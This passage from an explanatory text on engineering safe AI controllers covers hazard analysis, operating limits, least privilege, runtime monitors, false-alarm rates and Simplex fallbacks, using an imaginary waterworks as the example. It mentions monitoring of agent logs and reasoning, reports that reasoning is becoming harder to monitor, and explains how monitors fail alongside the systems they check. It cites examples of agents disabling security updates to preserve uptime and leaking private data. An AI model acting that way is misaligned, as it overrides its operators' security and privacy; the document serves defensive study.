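First, the controller may fail to raise the dose when demand rises. Heavy rain washes dissolved organic matter into the river. Much of it passes through the filters without clouding the water, so the controller's inputs hardly change. If demand climbs from 1.2 to 2.2 mg/L, a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves no residual. By the time the analyser shows the drop, the tank holds 500 cubic metres of underdosed water. A more reliable analyser would not help, because the controller lacks a measurement it needs. The constraint is that the dose must rise before the water enters the tank, which requires a sensor for organic matter at the inlet.

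The opposite error is to raise the dose when the residual is already sufficient. Suppose a technician closes the analyser's sample line to clean a strainer. The chlorine in the trapped water decays, and the analyser accurately measures the falling level. The controller then adds chlorine to water that already has enough. As with the Mars lander, no part has failed. The constraint is that the controller must ignore the residual reading unless water is flowing through the sample line.

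The third unsafe action is to keep raising the dose for too long. Suppose the residual is 0.4 mg/L and the controller adds 0.4 mg/L to reach its target. The corrected water takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser. If the controller repeats the increase every five minutes until the reading changes, it raises the dose six times and sends water with a residual of 2.8 mg/L towards the town. A model fitted to ordinary days may have learned to wait 30 minutes. But at a night flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, the water takes 75 minutes, so the waiting time has to depend on the flow.

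A full analysis would also cover late commands, reductions in the dose and the operators' own actions.

### The operating envelope

These constraints, together with some arithmetic about the plant, give the controller's operating envelope:

| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual entering the network | 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L | Leaves a margin inside both legal figures |
| Dose | At most 3.5 mg/L | Keeps the residual below 4.0 mg/L whatever the demand |
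| Chlorine demand | At most 3.0 mg/L | A dose of 3.5 mg/L then still leaves 0.5 mg/L |
| Flow | 500 to 1,250 m³ an hour | Keeps the time in the tank between 24 and 60 minutes |
| Water temperature | At least 5 °C | Chlorine works more slowly in cold water |
| Cloudiness after filtering | At most 0.3 units (NTU) | EPA requires this in 95% of monthly samples at plants with conventional filters |
| Analyser's sample line | Flowing | Prevents decisions based on trapped water |

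The upper limit on flow comes from the way chlorine disinfects. Its effect depends roughly on concentration multiplied by contact time, a product that water engineers call CT. Suppose this plant needs a CT of 12 mg·min/L at 5 °C. At the lowest permitted residual, the water must spend

12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 minutes

in the tank, so the flow cannot exceed 500 m³ ÷ 0.4 h = 1,250 m³ an hour. This assumes that all the water takes equally long to pass through. In a real tank some of it takes a short cut, and engineers reduce the assumed time accordingly. The lower limit on flow has a different basis: the records contain too few hours below 500 cubic metres an hour to test the controller there.

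Most rows in the table describe conditions that a monitor has to check, but the dose cap physically limits what the controller can do. River water contains no chlorine before dosing, so the residual can never exceed the dose. A cap of 3.5 mg/L leaves room for a combined error of 14% in the pump and flow meter. A simple device at the pump, separate from the AI, can enforce the cap, but it has to account for the flow. Adding 3.5 kilograms of chlorine an hour gives a dose of 3.5 mg/L at normal flow and 7 mg/L at half that flow.

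### Finding a limit by testing

Often no formula connects a condition to a loss, so engineers have to find the limits of safe operation by experiment. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL-STPA* for a simulated delivery drone flown by a neural network. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Such a network has no separate navigation or braking module to put in a control diagram, so they divided the mission into phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing) and looked for unsafe actions in each.

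For obstacle avoidance they found four: no avoidance when the drone approaches an obstacle, avoidance when there is no obstacle, avoidance that comes too late, and avoidance that is too weak. They then flew the drone past a simulated tree in increasing wind:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9.0 m/s | 55% |
| 18.0 m/s | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the drone's success rate in still air to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most failures to the drone steering away from obstacles too strongly or too weakly, and concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s among obstacles of consistent size.

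The tests show clearly that performance collapses between 4.5 and 9 m/s, but they only weakly support calling the drone safe in lighter wind. The flight paths that Senczyszyn and colleagues published cover 20 flights per condition. If the wind tests were the same size, a 95% success rate means one failure in 20, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres on flights that counted as successes, so it had not yet shown safe behaviour in any wind by the researchers' own constraint. They proposed retraining it with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the results. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases and that a simulator may differ from real flight.

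### Limiting what the system may do

An envelope limits the conditions in which a system acts. The system's authority, meaning the commands it can give and the data and equipment it can reach, also needs limits. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. The chlorine controller needs to read its sensors and write one number, the dose. It does not need to change alarm settings, recalibrate the analyser or adjust the device that enforces the dose cap. If it could adjust that device, a fault in the controller could remove the protection against that fault.

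Being able to undo an action justifies giving the system wider authority over it. Whether an action is reversible can depend on how soon somebody notices it. An operator can correct the dose setting at any time, but staff can divert overdosed water to waste only while it is in the tank, which is 30 minutes at normal flow. After that, it is in the pipes under the streets. Similarly, if the backup system keeps copies for a week, staff have a week to restore a file that a software agent deleted. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, call for tighter limits or a person's approval each time.

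An operator can also widen the scope in stages. The chlorine controller might first only recommend doses to staff. Next it could set the dose itself in dry weather, within 0.3 mg/L of the operator's figure, and later work across the whole envelope. Each step needs evidence from the conditions it adds. If the river has 12 storms a year, collecting 30 would take two and a half years. Correct responses to all 30 would show with 95% confidence only that the controller mishandles fewer than one storm in ten. The storms in the original records don't count towards the 30, because engineers used them to fit the model. Some operators will find this too slow and rely more on simulation, or leave storms to staff permanently.

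Controls must keep pace with the scope of operation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, includes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the system's actual capabilities and autonomy.

### Official guidance on software agents

Six national cyber agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and (with two) the United States, issued joint advice on software agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks into five categories:

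- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only once, at start-up, so that the agent can still use them after they should have lapsed.
- Behaviour risks include unwanted shortcuts. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
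- Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and outside software. One agent may invent a fact that the next accepts as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a decision and their logs are fragmented, so that nobody can tell which one caused an error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases and rolling both back after failures. The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

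The guidance is expert advice illustrated with invented scenarios. It gives no figures on how often such failures occur and doesn't define "low-risk". STPA, which the agencies recommend by name, can help identify low-risk tasks, because an analyst can use it to trace each action an agent could take to a possible loss. Even an agent that only writes a weekly summary of chlorine readings at the waterworks could affect the water if a figure is wrong and staff use the summary to choose the dose for periods of manual control. Setting the dose directly would plainly not be a low-risk task for a software agent. The guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, so it does not rule out the chlorine controller, whose narrower model has one numerical output.

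### When nobody can list everything an agent might do

All these limits seem to depend on designers knowing what the system could do, which they don't for a general software agent. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unanticipated sequences and develop capabilities that nobody designed. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, without counting differences in what each call contains. An agent that can write and run its own code has no fixed list of actions.

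A strong objection to relying on a list of forbidden actions is that anything the designers forget remains allowed. A list of permitted actions blocks whatever they forget, which usually makes the system less useful and prompts a user to complain. This list still needs upkeep, because an update may give a permitted tool new functions. It also cannot prevent harm from a sequence of individually permitted actions.

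*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses such sequences by restricting the flow of data. Its example is an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send emails. When a user's medical appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. Each step is permitted, but together they reveal private information. Using an adapted form of STPA, Doshi and colleagues derive the rule that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against this rule, so nobody would have to foresee the sequence that led to the email.

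Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This result applies to the model. A working version would depend on correct labels, because the email would still go out if the calendar labeled the appointment as public. They also limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

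The chlorine dose cap works on the same principle. It holds whether the excessive command comes from a blocked sample line, a bad update or an intruder in the controller. No equally simple limit protects against too little chlorine. A minimum dose would help on most days, but a large enough rise in chlorine demand could consume all of it. Some harms from software agents, such as a false promise to a customer, have no measurable boundary. If designers cannot state an enforceable limit for an action and nobody could undo the harm, the safest choice is to leave that action out of the system's scope. Doshi and colleagues likewise accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy, or no agent at all.

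## Building monitors that detect trouble during operation

Once engineers have set the limits of operation, they need a monitor, a component that checks inputs, states, outputs or actions during operation and signals when they fall outside those limits. The NIST framework leaves the choice of monitoring method open. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review, quotes repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods.

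Three measures describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real events that raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise one, and the delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which covers sensor networks, also counts an alarm as false if it comes before the fault begins. Without that rule, a monitor whose alarm sounded constantly would have a perfect detection rate and no delay.

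### Fixed bounds and control charts

The simplest monitor compares a reading with fixed limits. At the imaginary waterworks, it would raise an alarm when the chlorine residual leaves the range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. Engineers usually add a limit on how fast a reading may change and a check that the data are fresh, because an analyser that has sent exactly 0.80 for six hours has probably frozen. Fixed limits mainly support safety. They cannot detect an error that leaves every reading in range. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup, which may not set off any alarm about the robot's health.

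Statistical process control sets its limits from the process's own history. Walter Shewhart pioneered it in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation from variation with a particular cause (Burger, 2025, *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*). An engineer collects readings from a stable period and sets limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the residual averages 0.80 mg/L with a standard deviation of 0.05, the limits are 0.65 and 0.95. A reading of 0.60 then raises an alarm while the water is still within its operating envelope, which gives staff time to look for the cause.

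These control charts relate to reliability. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of ordinary readings fall outside the limits, or about 1,400 false alarms a year at one reading a minute. With skewed data, the chart can produce more false alarms or miss real shifts. A chart for one quantity also cannot detect an odd combination of ordinary values, such as a dosing pump running at its night-time speed during the daytime peak in flow. Charts that combine several quantities can detect this, but the combined figure does not show which quantity caused the alarm.

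### Inputs unlike the training data

To support validity and robustness, some monitors measure how much each new set of inputs differs from the training records, because a model can be unreliable in conditions that its training data barely covered. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. After training on normal records, it reconstructs familiar inputs accurately but unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error signals unfamiliar conditions.

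A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs may flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. At the waterworks, heavy rain raises chlorine demand but hardly changes the controller's inputs, so the monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

Sensors can also drift, and chlorine sensors need frequent calibration. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, simulated two water networks with a toxic contaminant and some chlorine sensors that read 2% low. Their autoencoder-based monitor treats a small shift in the data as drift and retrains itself, but treats a larger shift as possible contamination. In four six-month runs, it produced 122 to 266 false positives and 7 to 34 false negatives per run. Li and colleagues think drift caused most of the false positives. They tuned the thresholds separately for each scenario, so results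 would probably be worse at a plant facing an unknown contaminant. A monitor that retrains to adapt to gradual change may also come to accept a slowly developing fault as normal.

### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A model's stated uncertainty is useful to an operator only if it is calibrated, so that ranges described as 99% certain contain the true value about 99% of the time. Conformal prediction can produce such ranges from almost any model. Suppose a model predicts the chlorine residual at the outlet from the earlier dose, flow and temperature. The version that Burger describes would work like this:

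1. Engineers fit the model to some of the records from stable operation and set others aside as a calibration set. Here the calibration set has n = 999 records.
2. For each calibration record they calculate a score, the absolute difference between the predicted and the measured residual.
3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, here 1%.
4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.99 × 1,000, so they take the 990th score. Suppose it is 0.12 mg/L.
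5. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the measured residual differs from the prediction by more than 0.12 mg/L. A prediction of 0.80 gives a range of 0.68 to 0.92, so a measurement of 0.60 raises an alarm.

The method works because, if the new record comes from the same conditions as the calibration records, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th calibration score only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 1%. The argument requires neither a normal distribution nor a good model, although a poor model produces ranges too wide to be useful. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the engineers need at least 999 calibration records, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of records.

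The crucial assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the records carries no information. Plant data often violate it because readings taken a minute apart resemble each other and January readings differ from July readings. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average rate. A rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% on the 95% of days that are dry and 10.5% on the rest.

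The guarantee also applies to each check separately, so over 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents monitors that instead limit the probability of any false alarm during a run of fixed length. They test whether a barrier certificate still holds. A barrier certificate is a mathematical argument that a system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. On two benchmark systems with valid certificates, two versions of the monitor had alarm rates of at most 11.4% and 3.5%, both below the chosen limit.

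Conformal monitors support validity and reliability. They control false alarms but put no limit on missed faults. In the example above, a drift of 0.10 mg/L in the analyser could go undetected because it is smaller than the threshold. Burger suggests adjusting the scores for local variability, so that the range widens in noisy or unfamiliar conditions. A sudden widening could then serve as a warning before the residual changes.

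### Rules about the sequence of events

Some dangerous sequences consist of steps that are each within limits. To detect them, engineers write formal rules, and a program checks the system's log against them as events arrive. One rule for the waterworks could forbid a second increase in the dose until water from the first increase has reached the analyser. If the controller raises the dose at 10:00 and again at 10:05, before that water has arrived, the program can raise an alarm at 10:05 because the rule refers only to past events. A rule that requires an operator to acknowledge each alarm within ten minutes can take up to ten minutes to check.

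Such rules support safety, and those that cover permissions and approvals also support security and accountability. Rules cannot detect a harm that none of them describes or an event that is not logged.

### Reviewing an agent's actions and logs

A software agent's log records its tool calls, messages and changes to files. People or software can review the log for mistakes and unauthorised actions, which supports security and accountability. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques for AI systems are new and their limits poorly understood. Organisations often use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for this kind of oversight.

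Simpler programs can check logs too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) converts logs into a map of the states an agent passes through during a task. The monitor raises an alarm if the agent keeps circling through the same states or stays in one for five steps or more. On logs from a programming agent, a strict threshold for circling gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The check takes 0.006 milliseconds per log, so it could supplement other monitors with little extra computing time. On some other sets of logs, the map was too coarse and the monitor raised too many alarms.

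Log review cannot cover actions that the log does not record. An entry may also show that an agent sent a customer a message, but not whether the message was true.

### Estimating a hidden risk state

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates risks nobody can measure directly. CENTRY treats the monitored system as a black box and uses only its inputs, its actions and a record of earlier interventions. It represents risk as three hidden quantities that change slowly, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. A fourth, faster quantity represents the normal course of interaction. CENTRY repeats four stages:

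- **Predict:** a statistical model assigns probabilities to the system's next interaction.
- **Surprise:** CENTRY calculates −ln p, where p is the probability that the model had assigned to what then happened. Unlikely events score high.
- **Explain:** it updates its estimates of the hidden risks to account for the behaviour.
- **Learn:** it adjusts its own model and its policy for choosing interventions.

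If a risk estimate exceeds its limit, CENTRY selects an intervention, such as removing a data source.

In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. It usually answers cautiously, so CENTRY assigns a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without sources. When such an answer appears, the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. CENTRY then puts the probability of a raised data risk at 98%, compared with 1% for hardware and 4% for the model. It disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The forecast data risk then falls to 2%.

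Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration. They report no experiments, so CENTRY has no measured detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, but they prove mathematical bounds under stated conditions. For example, if the risk estimate is normally distributed around its usual level and the threshold is three standard deviations above that level, their formula limits false alarms to ½e^(−4.5), or about 0.56% of checks. Their bound on delay is less useful because it assumes that CENTRY's model correctly describes the risk's new behaviour from the moment the risk changes, which would rarely be true of an unexpected fault.

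CENTRY is relevant to validity and reliability, and to accountability if it can trace trouble to its source. But a data fault and a model fault may produce identical behaviour, in which case they cannot be distinguished by observation. Surprise also measures only how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is.

### Two evaluations with measured results

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models. One monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has made too little progress for too long. The researchers used one batch of attempts to set its threshold, aiming for false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, and another batch to measure its performance. Each attempt could last up to 220 steps.

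*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) evaluates a small neural network for detecting anomalies in sequences of readings from SWaT, a water-treatment test bed. The network detected 13,387 of 13,495 anomalous sequences and raised false alarms on 342 of 16,496 normal ones. These counts do not measure how soon it detected each anomaly.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean time of alarm in failed attempts |
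|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE, robot model OpenVLA-OFT | 87.9% | 7.25% of successful attempts | Step 133 of 220 |
| RESCUE, robot model π0.5 | 51.9% | 7.04% of successful attempts | Step 129 of 220 |
| Ti-iLSTM, water treatment | 99.2% | 2.1% of normal sequences | No figure |

The detection rate was 87.9%, but the alarms came late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of the simulation at regular points and restarted it from each one many times. In 34 of the 66 failures with OpenVLA-OFT, they found at least one point from which the robot could probably still finish the task, either by continuing or through a scripted recovery movement. The last such point came at a median of step 64, about 70 steps before the mean alarm.

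They also calculated whether stopping the robot at each alarm was worthwhile. Stopping a failed attempt at step 133 saves 87 steps, which under their assumptions is worth 0.09 of the cost of a reset. A needless stop costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again. Since only 13.7% of attempts failed, the monitor would save money only with a false-alarm rate below 1.01%. At 7.25%, never intervening was cheaper. This calculation counts only time and resets, so it does not apply to a robot that could injure someone, where a much higher false-alarm rate might be acceptable.

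### Why most alarms can be false

In the SWaT test, 45% of the sequences were anomalous. Trouble is much rarer in most working plants, so an alarm there is less likely to be real. Suppose a monitor at the waterworks checks the chlorine residual once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks. Suppose also that the residual leaves its permitted range five times a year and the monitor catches 95% of these excursions.

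- False alarms: 525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 a year
- Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 a year
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 526) ≈ 0.9%

Staff would receive about ten false alarms a week and a real one every 11 weeks. Even catching all five excursions would raise the share of real alarms to only 0.94%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine per million checks. A monitor that checked once a minute with Ti-iLSTM's false-alarm rate of 2.1% would raise about 10,900 false alarms a year.

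*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the monitor. An operator who has just investigated a hundred false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm, even if it is real.

Some monitors do much better in the field. *AquaFusionNet* (2025) describes a system that combines microscope images with water-quality sensor readings. Over six months at seven sites, laboratory tests confirmed all but 2.3% of its high-risk alerts. That figure is a share of alerts, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.1% of checks above. It also depends on how often contamination occurs at those sites.

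### Reducing false alarms and the cost in delay

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several abnormal readings in a row. Requiring two consecutive readings would cut the 526 false alarms to about one every two years if errors were independent. But a bubble or a dirty sensor can distort several readings in a row, so the table assumes that each false reading has a 30% chance of being followed by another. It also assumes that the monitor still catches 95% of the excursions.

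| Abnormal readings required in a row | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 0.9% | None |
| 2 | 158 | 2.9% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 47 | 9% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 53% | 4 minutes |

At normal flow, a four-minute delay lets another 67 cubic metres of wrongly dosed water into the pipe network. An excursion shorter than about four minutes would not trigger an alarm.

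An independent second sensor can avoid that wait. If both analysers must agree before an alarm is raised and their errors are independent, false alarms again fall to about one every two years, but the detection rate falls from 95% to about 90% because either analyser can miss an excursion. If 10% of false readings instead come from a shared cause, such as a common sample line, about 53 false alarms a year remain. A technician's hand test is more independent, but if it takes ten minutes, 167 cubic metres pass in the meantime.

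Extra sensors make false alarms more frequent if any one sensor can raise the alarm. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) examines this problem in water networks. With ten independent sensors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Engineers can require two sensors to agree or use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of sensors. The correction tends to be too strict when sensors respond to the same conditions, so the monitor can miss small leaks.

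Combining different kinds of sensors can also reduce missed events. A version of AquaFusionNet without the microscope images missed 3.8% of rare contamination events that were visible to the eye but affected the other sensors only weakly. The combined system missed 1.1% of all laboratory-confirmed events.

Graded alarms call for the most urgent response only when the evidence is strongest. The waterworks could log every abnormal reading, ask an operator to look after three in a row and raise an urgent alarm after five. If each investigation takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 8 hours a year on false alarms by waiting for three readings, compared with 88 hours if they investigated every abnormal one. During a real excursion, two minutes would pass before anyone looked and four before the urgent alarm. A very low reading could raise the urgent alarm immediately, since waiting for confirmation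 would put more people at risk. Designers decide separately what staff or equipment do at each grade.

### Validating the monitor

Engineers can validate a monitor by introducing known faults and recording which ones it detects and how quickly. If it detects all 59 representative faults in a test, they can state with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 95%. If it misses one, they need a test of 93 faults to make the same claim. At five real excursions a year, collecting 59 would take almost 12 years, so most of the faults have to be artificial, which limits the test mostly to faults the engineers have thought of.

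Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate requires normal data that was not used to set its threshold. In the RESCUE experiments, a monitor that read the robot model's internal signals was set to a target false-alarm rate of 5% but raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts in the final test. *Physical AI* points out that an alarm is not false merely because somebody intervened and the failure never happened. To label such alarms correctly, operators need independent evidence of whether a fault was developing.

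Test data can contain accidental clues to whether an attempt failed. Every failed attempt in the RESCUE experiments ran to the 220-step limit, so a score based only on an attempt's length separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted the comparison to the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Comparing a monitor with a score based only on elapsed time helps reveal this kind of error.

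When a monitor checks formal rules, a second program can verify its results. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tests a rule checker on 18 logs from simulated medical evacuations. An independent checking program flagged the same six points in time and no others. This is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but it does not show that they are the right rules. Reviews of agents' logs have no exact reference to compare against. AISI tested one of its log monitors against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, and treated the monitor's later counts as lower bounds because it could still miss some cases.

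Validation should include failures of the monitor itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts as ways monitors fail. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that components report an "unknown" or degraded status when data are missing or uncertainty is too high. A tester can unplug the chlorine analyser and check that the display shows "unknown" rather than the last good reading.

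### When the monitor fails with the system

A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller can fail when the controller does. If the only chlorine analyser reads 0.8 mg/L when the true residual is 0.3 mg/L, the controller leaves the dose alone and the monitor raises no alarm. Sharing a model causes a similar problem. If the model underestimates chlorine demand during a storm, the controller sets the dose too low, and a monitor that uses the same model to check each dose in advance approves it.

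Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses 5% of these errors. One error then goes undetected every 20,000 hours. If 20% of the errors come from a shared analyser and the monitor misses all of those, the share it misses rises to

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

and an undetected error occurs about every 4,200 hours. Even a perfect detection rate for the other errors would only extend this to 5,000 hours, so separating the sensors would help far more than improving the detection method.

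The same concern applies when one language model reviews another, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Using a different model may help, but two models trained on similar data can still make the same errors. At the waterworks, a second analyser with its own sample line and power supply would remove several shared causes of failure. Both analysers could still be wrong if a technician calibrated them with the same faulty reference solution.

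## Switching a physical system to a safe fallback

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if something else can take control in time. Designers need a fallback that can run the process and a rule for switching to it before the process is beyond recovery.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. It has three parts:

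- **The high-performance controller** does the work in normal conditions. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- **The safe controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify, but usually does the job less well.
- **The decision module** checks the state of the process at every control step and connects one of the two controllers to the equipment.

The argument for safety depends on the safe controller and the decision module, so engineers can retrain the high-performance controller without verifying it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that Simplex began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. They apply it to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. The network runs on the same chip as the safe controller, but a hypervisor (software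 that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines) keeps the two apart. In one of their systems, the network cannot directly access the sensors or the motor. It receives readings from the safe side and sends back a proposed command.

Zheng and colleagues proposed Simplex in October 2026 as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models).

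At the imaginary waterworks, the fallback could be a fixed dose of 3.0 mg/L, with the pump speed following the flow. On an ordinary day, when 1.2 mg/L reacts, this leaves a residual of 1.8 mg/L. In a storm that raises demand to 2.2 mg/L, it leaves 0.8 mg/L. Both are within the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. The fallback is cruder than the AI controller and uses an extra 24 kilograms of chlorine on an ordinary day, but an engineer can check it with one subtraction. The same subtraction shows that the residual stays in range only while demand is between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L.

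### When to hand over

No safe controller can recover from every state. A car travelling at speed will hit a wall one metre ahead even if it brakes perfectly. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it reliably returns the process to its target. Some of these states are still unacceptable because the process may break a safety limit on the way back, as when a robot hits a pedestrian while returning to its path. The recoverable set, R, is the region of attraction without these unacceptable states.

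The handover also takes time, during which the high-performance controller may keep making things worse. If x is the present state and τ is the total delay, the high-performance controller may stay in charge only while

Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

Reach(x, τ) is the set of states the process could reach within the delay, whatever the high-performance controller does. The condition is met only if the safe controller can recover from all of them. As soon as any of these states falls outside R, the decision module must switch to the safe controller.

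*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the architecture for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The decision module predicts the state the robot would reach by the next control step under the proposed command, and allows the command only if that state is recoverable.

Engineers have two main ways to estimate R. In Lyapunov analysis, they look for an energy-like quantity that always falls as the safe controller brings the process back. The resulting region is quick to check but often much smaller than the true one. In reachability analysis, they calculate all the states that can follow from a given set. This can match the true region more closely, but it takes a lot of computation and its overestimates accumulate.

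Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues later moved most of this work to the design stage in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They calculated the recoverable states separately for each range of path curvature, so the robot only had to look up the ranges that applied at runtime. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

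### The margin for the chlorine controller

The cap on the chlorine dose should keep the residual below 4.0 mg/L without any switching. Suppose, however, that a technician has left the cap switched off after maintenance, and a bad update makes the AI controller raise the dose steadily. The residual can then rise by 0.1 mg/L a minute. Suppose also that engineers have fitted an extra analyser near the tank's inlet, which the water reaches five minutes after dosing. The delay has three components:

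- detection takes 4 minutes, because the monitor waits for five high readings in a row
- switching the pump to the fallback takes 1 minute
- mixing and travel take 5 minutes, until the corrected water reaches the analyser.

In ten minutes the residual can rise by 1.0 mg/L, so the highest safe level for starting the handover is

4.0 − (10 × 0.1) = 3.0 mg/L

Automatic handover to the fallback is a last resort. An alarm alerts the operator when the concentration reaches 2.0 mg/L, the limit of the controller's operating envelope. If the concentration rises at its fastest rate, the operator has ten minutes to act before the handover begins. If the analyser can read 0.2 mg/L too low, the handover threshold has to be lowered to 2.8 mg/L.

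The threshold also depends on the flow. At 500 cubic metres an hour, half the normal flow, the water takes ten minutes to reach the analyser instead of five. This raises the total delay to 15 minutes and lowers the threshold to 2.5 mg/L.

The plant's analyser at the tank's outlet would not work for this purpose. Water takes 30 minutes to reach it, which makes the total delay 35 minutes and the possible rise 3.5 mg/L. The threshold would then be 0.5 mg/L, below the normal target of 0.8 mg/L, so the fallback would always be in control.

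### Filters that change an action

A safety filter leaves the AI controller in charge and alters its commands only as far as safety requires. Engineers first define a quantity h that measures the distance from a limit. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For the upper chlorine limit, h is 4.0 minus the residual. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

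dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink no faster than α times the margin that is left. With α = 0.1 per minute, the residual may rise by at most 0.20 mg/L a minute when it is at 2.0 mg/L, by 0.10 at 3.0 and by 0.01 at 3.9. At 4.0 it may not rise at all. If the condition always holds, the margin after t minutes is at least its starting value multiplied by exp(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Suppose the residual is 3.0 mg/L and the AI controller requests a dose that would raise it by 0.15 mg/L a minute. The filter substitutes the nearest permitted dose, which raises it by 0.10 mg/L a minute. Simplex would instead take control away from the AI controller entirely.

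The condition assumes that a command affects h immediately. Chlorine takes minutes to arrive, so engineers at the waterworks would have to calculate h from a predicted residual that includes the chlorine already on its way. Otherwise the filter could reach a point where no dose setting satisfies the condition, because the overdosed water is already in the tank.

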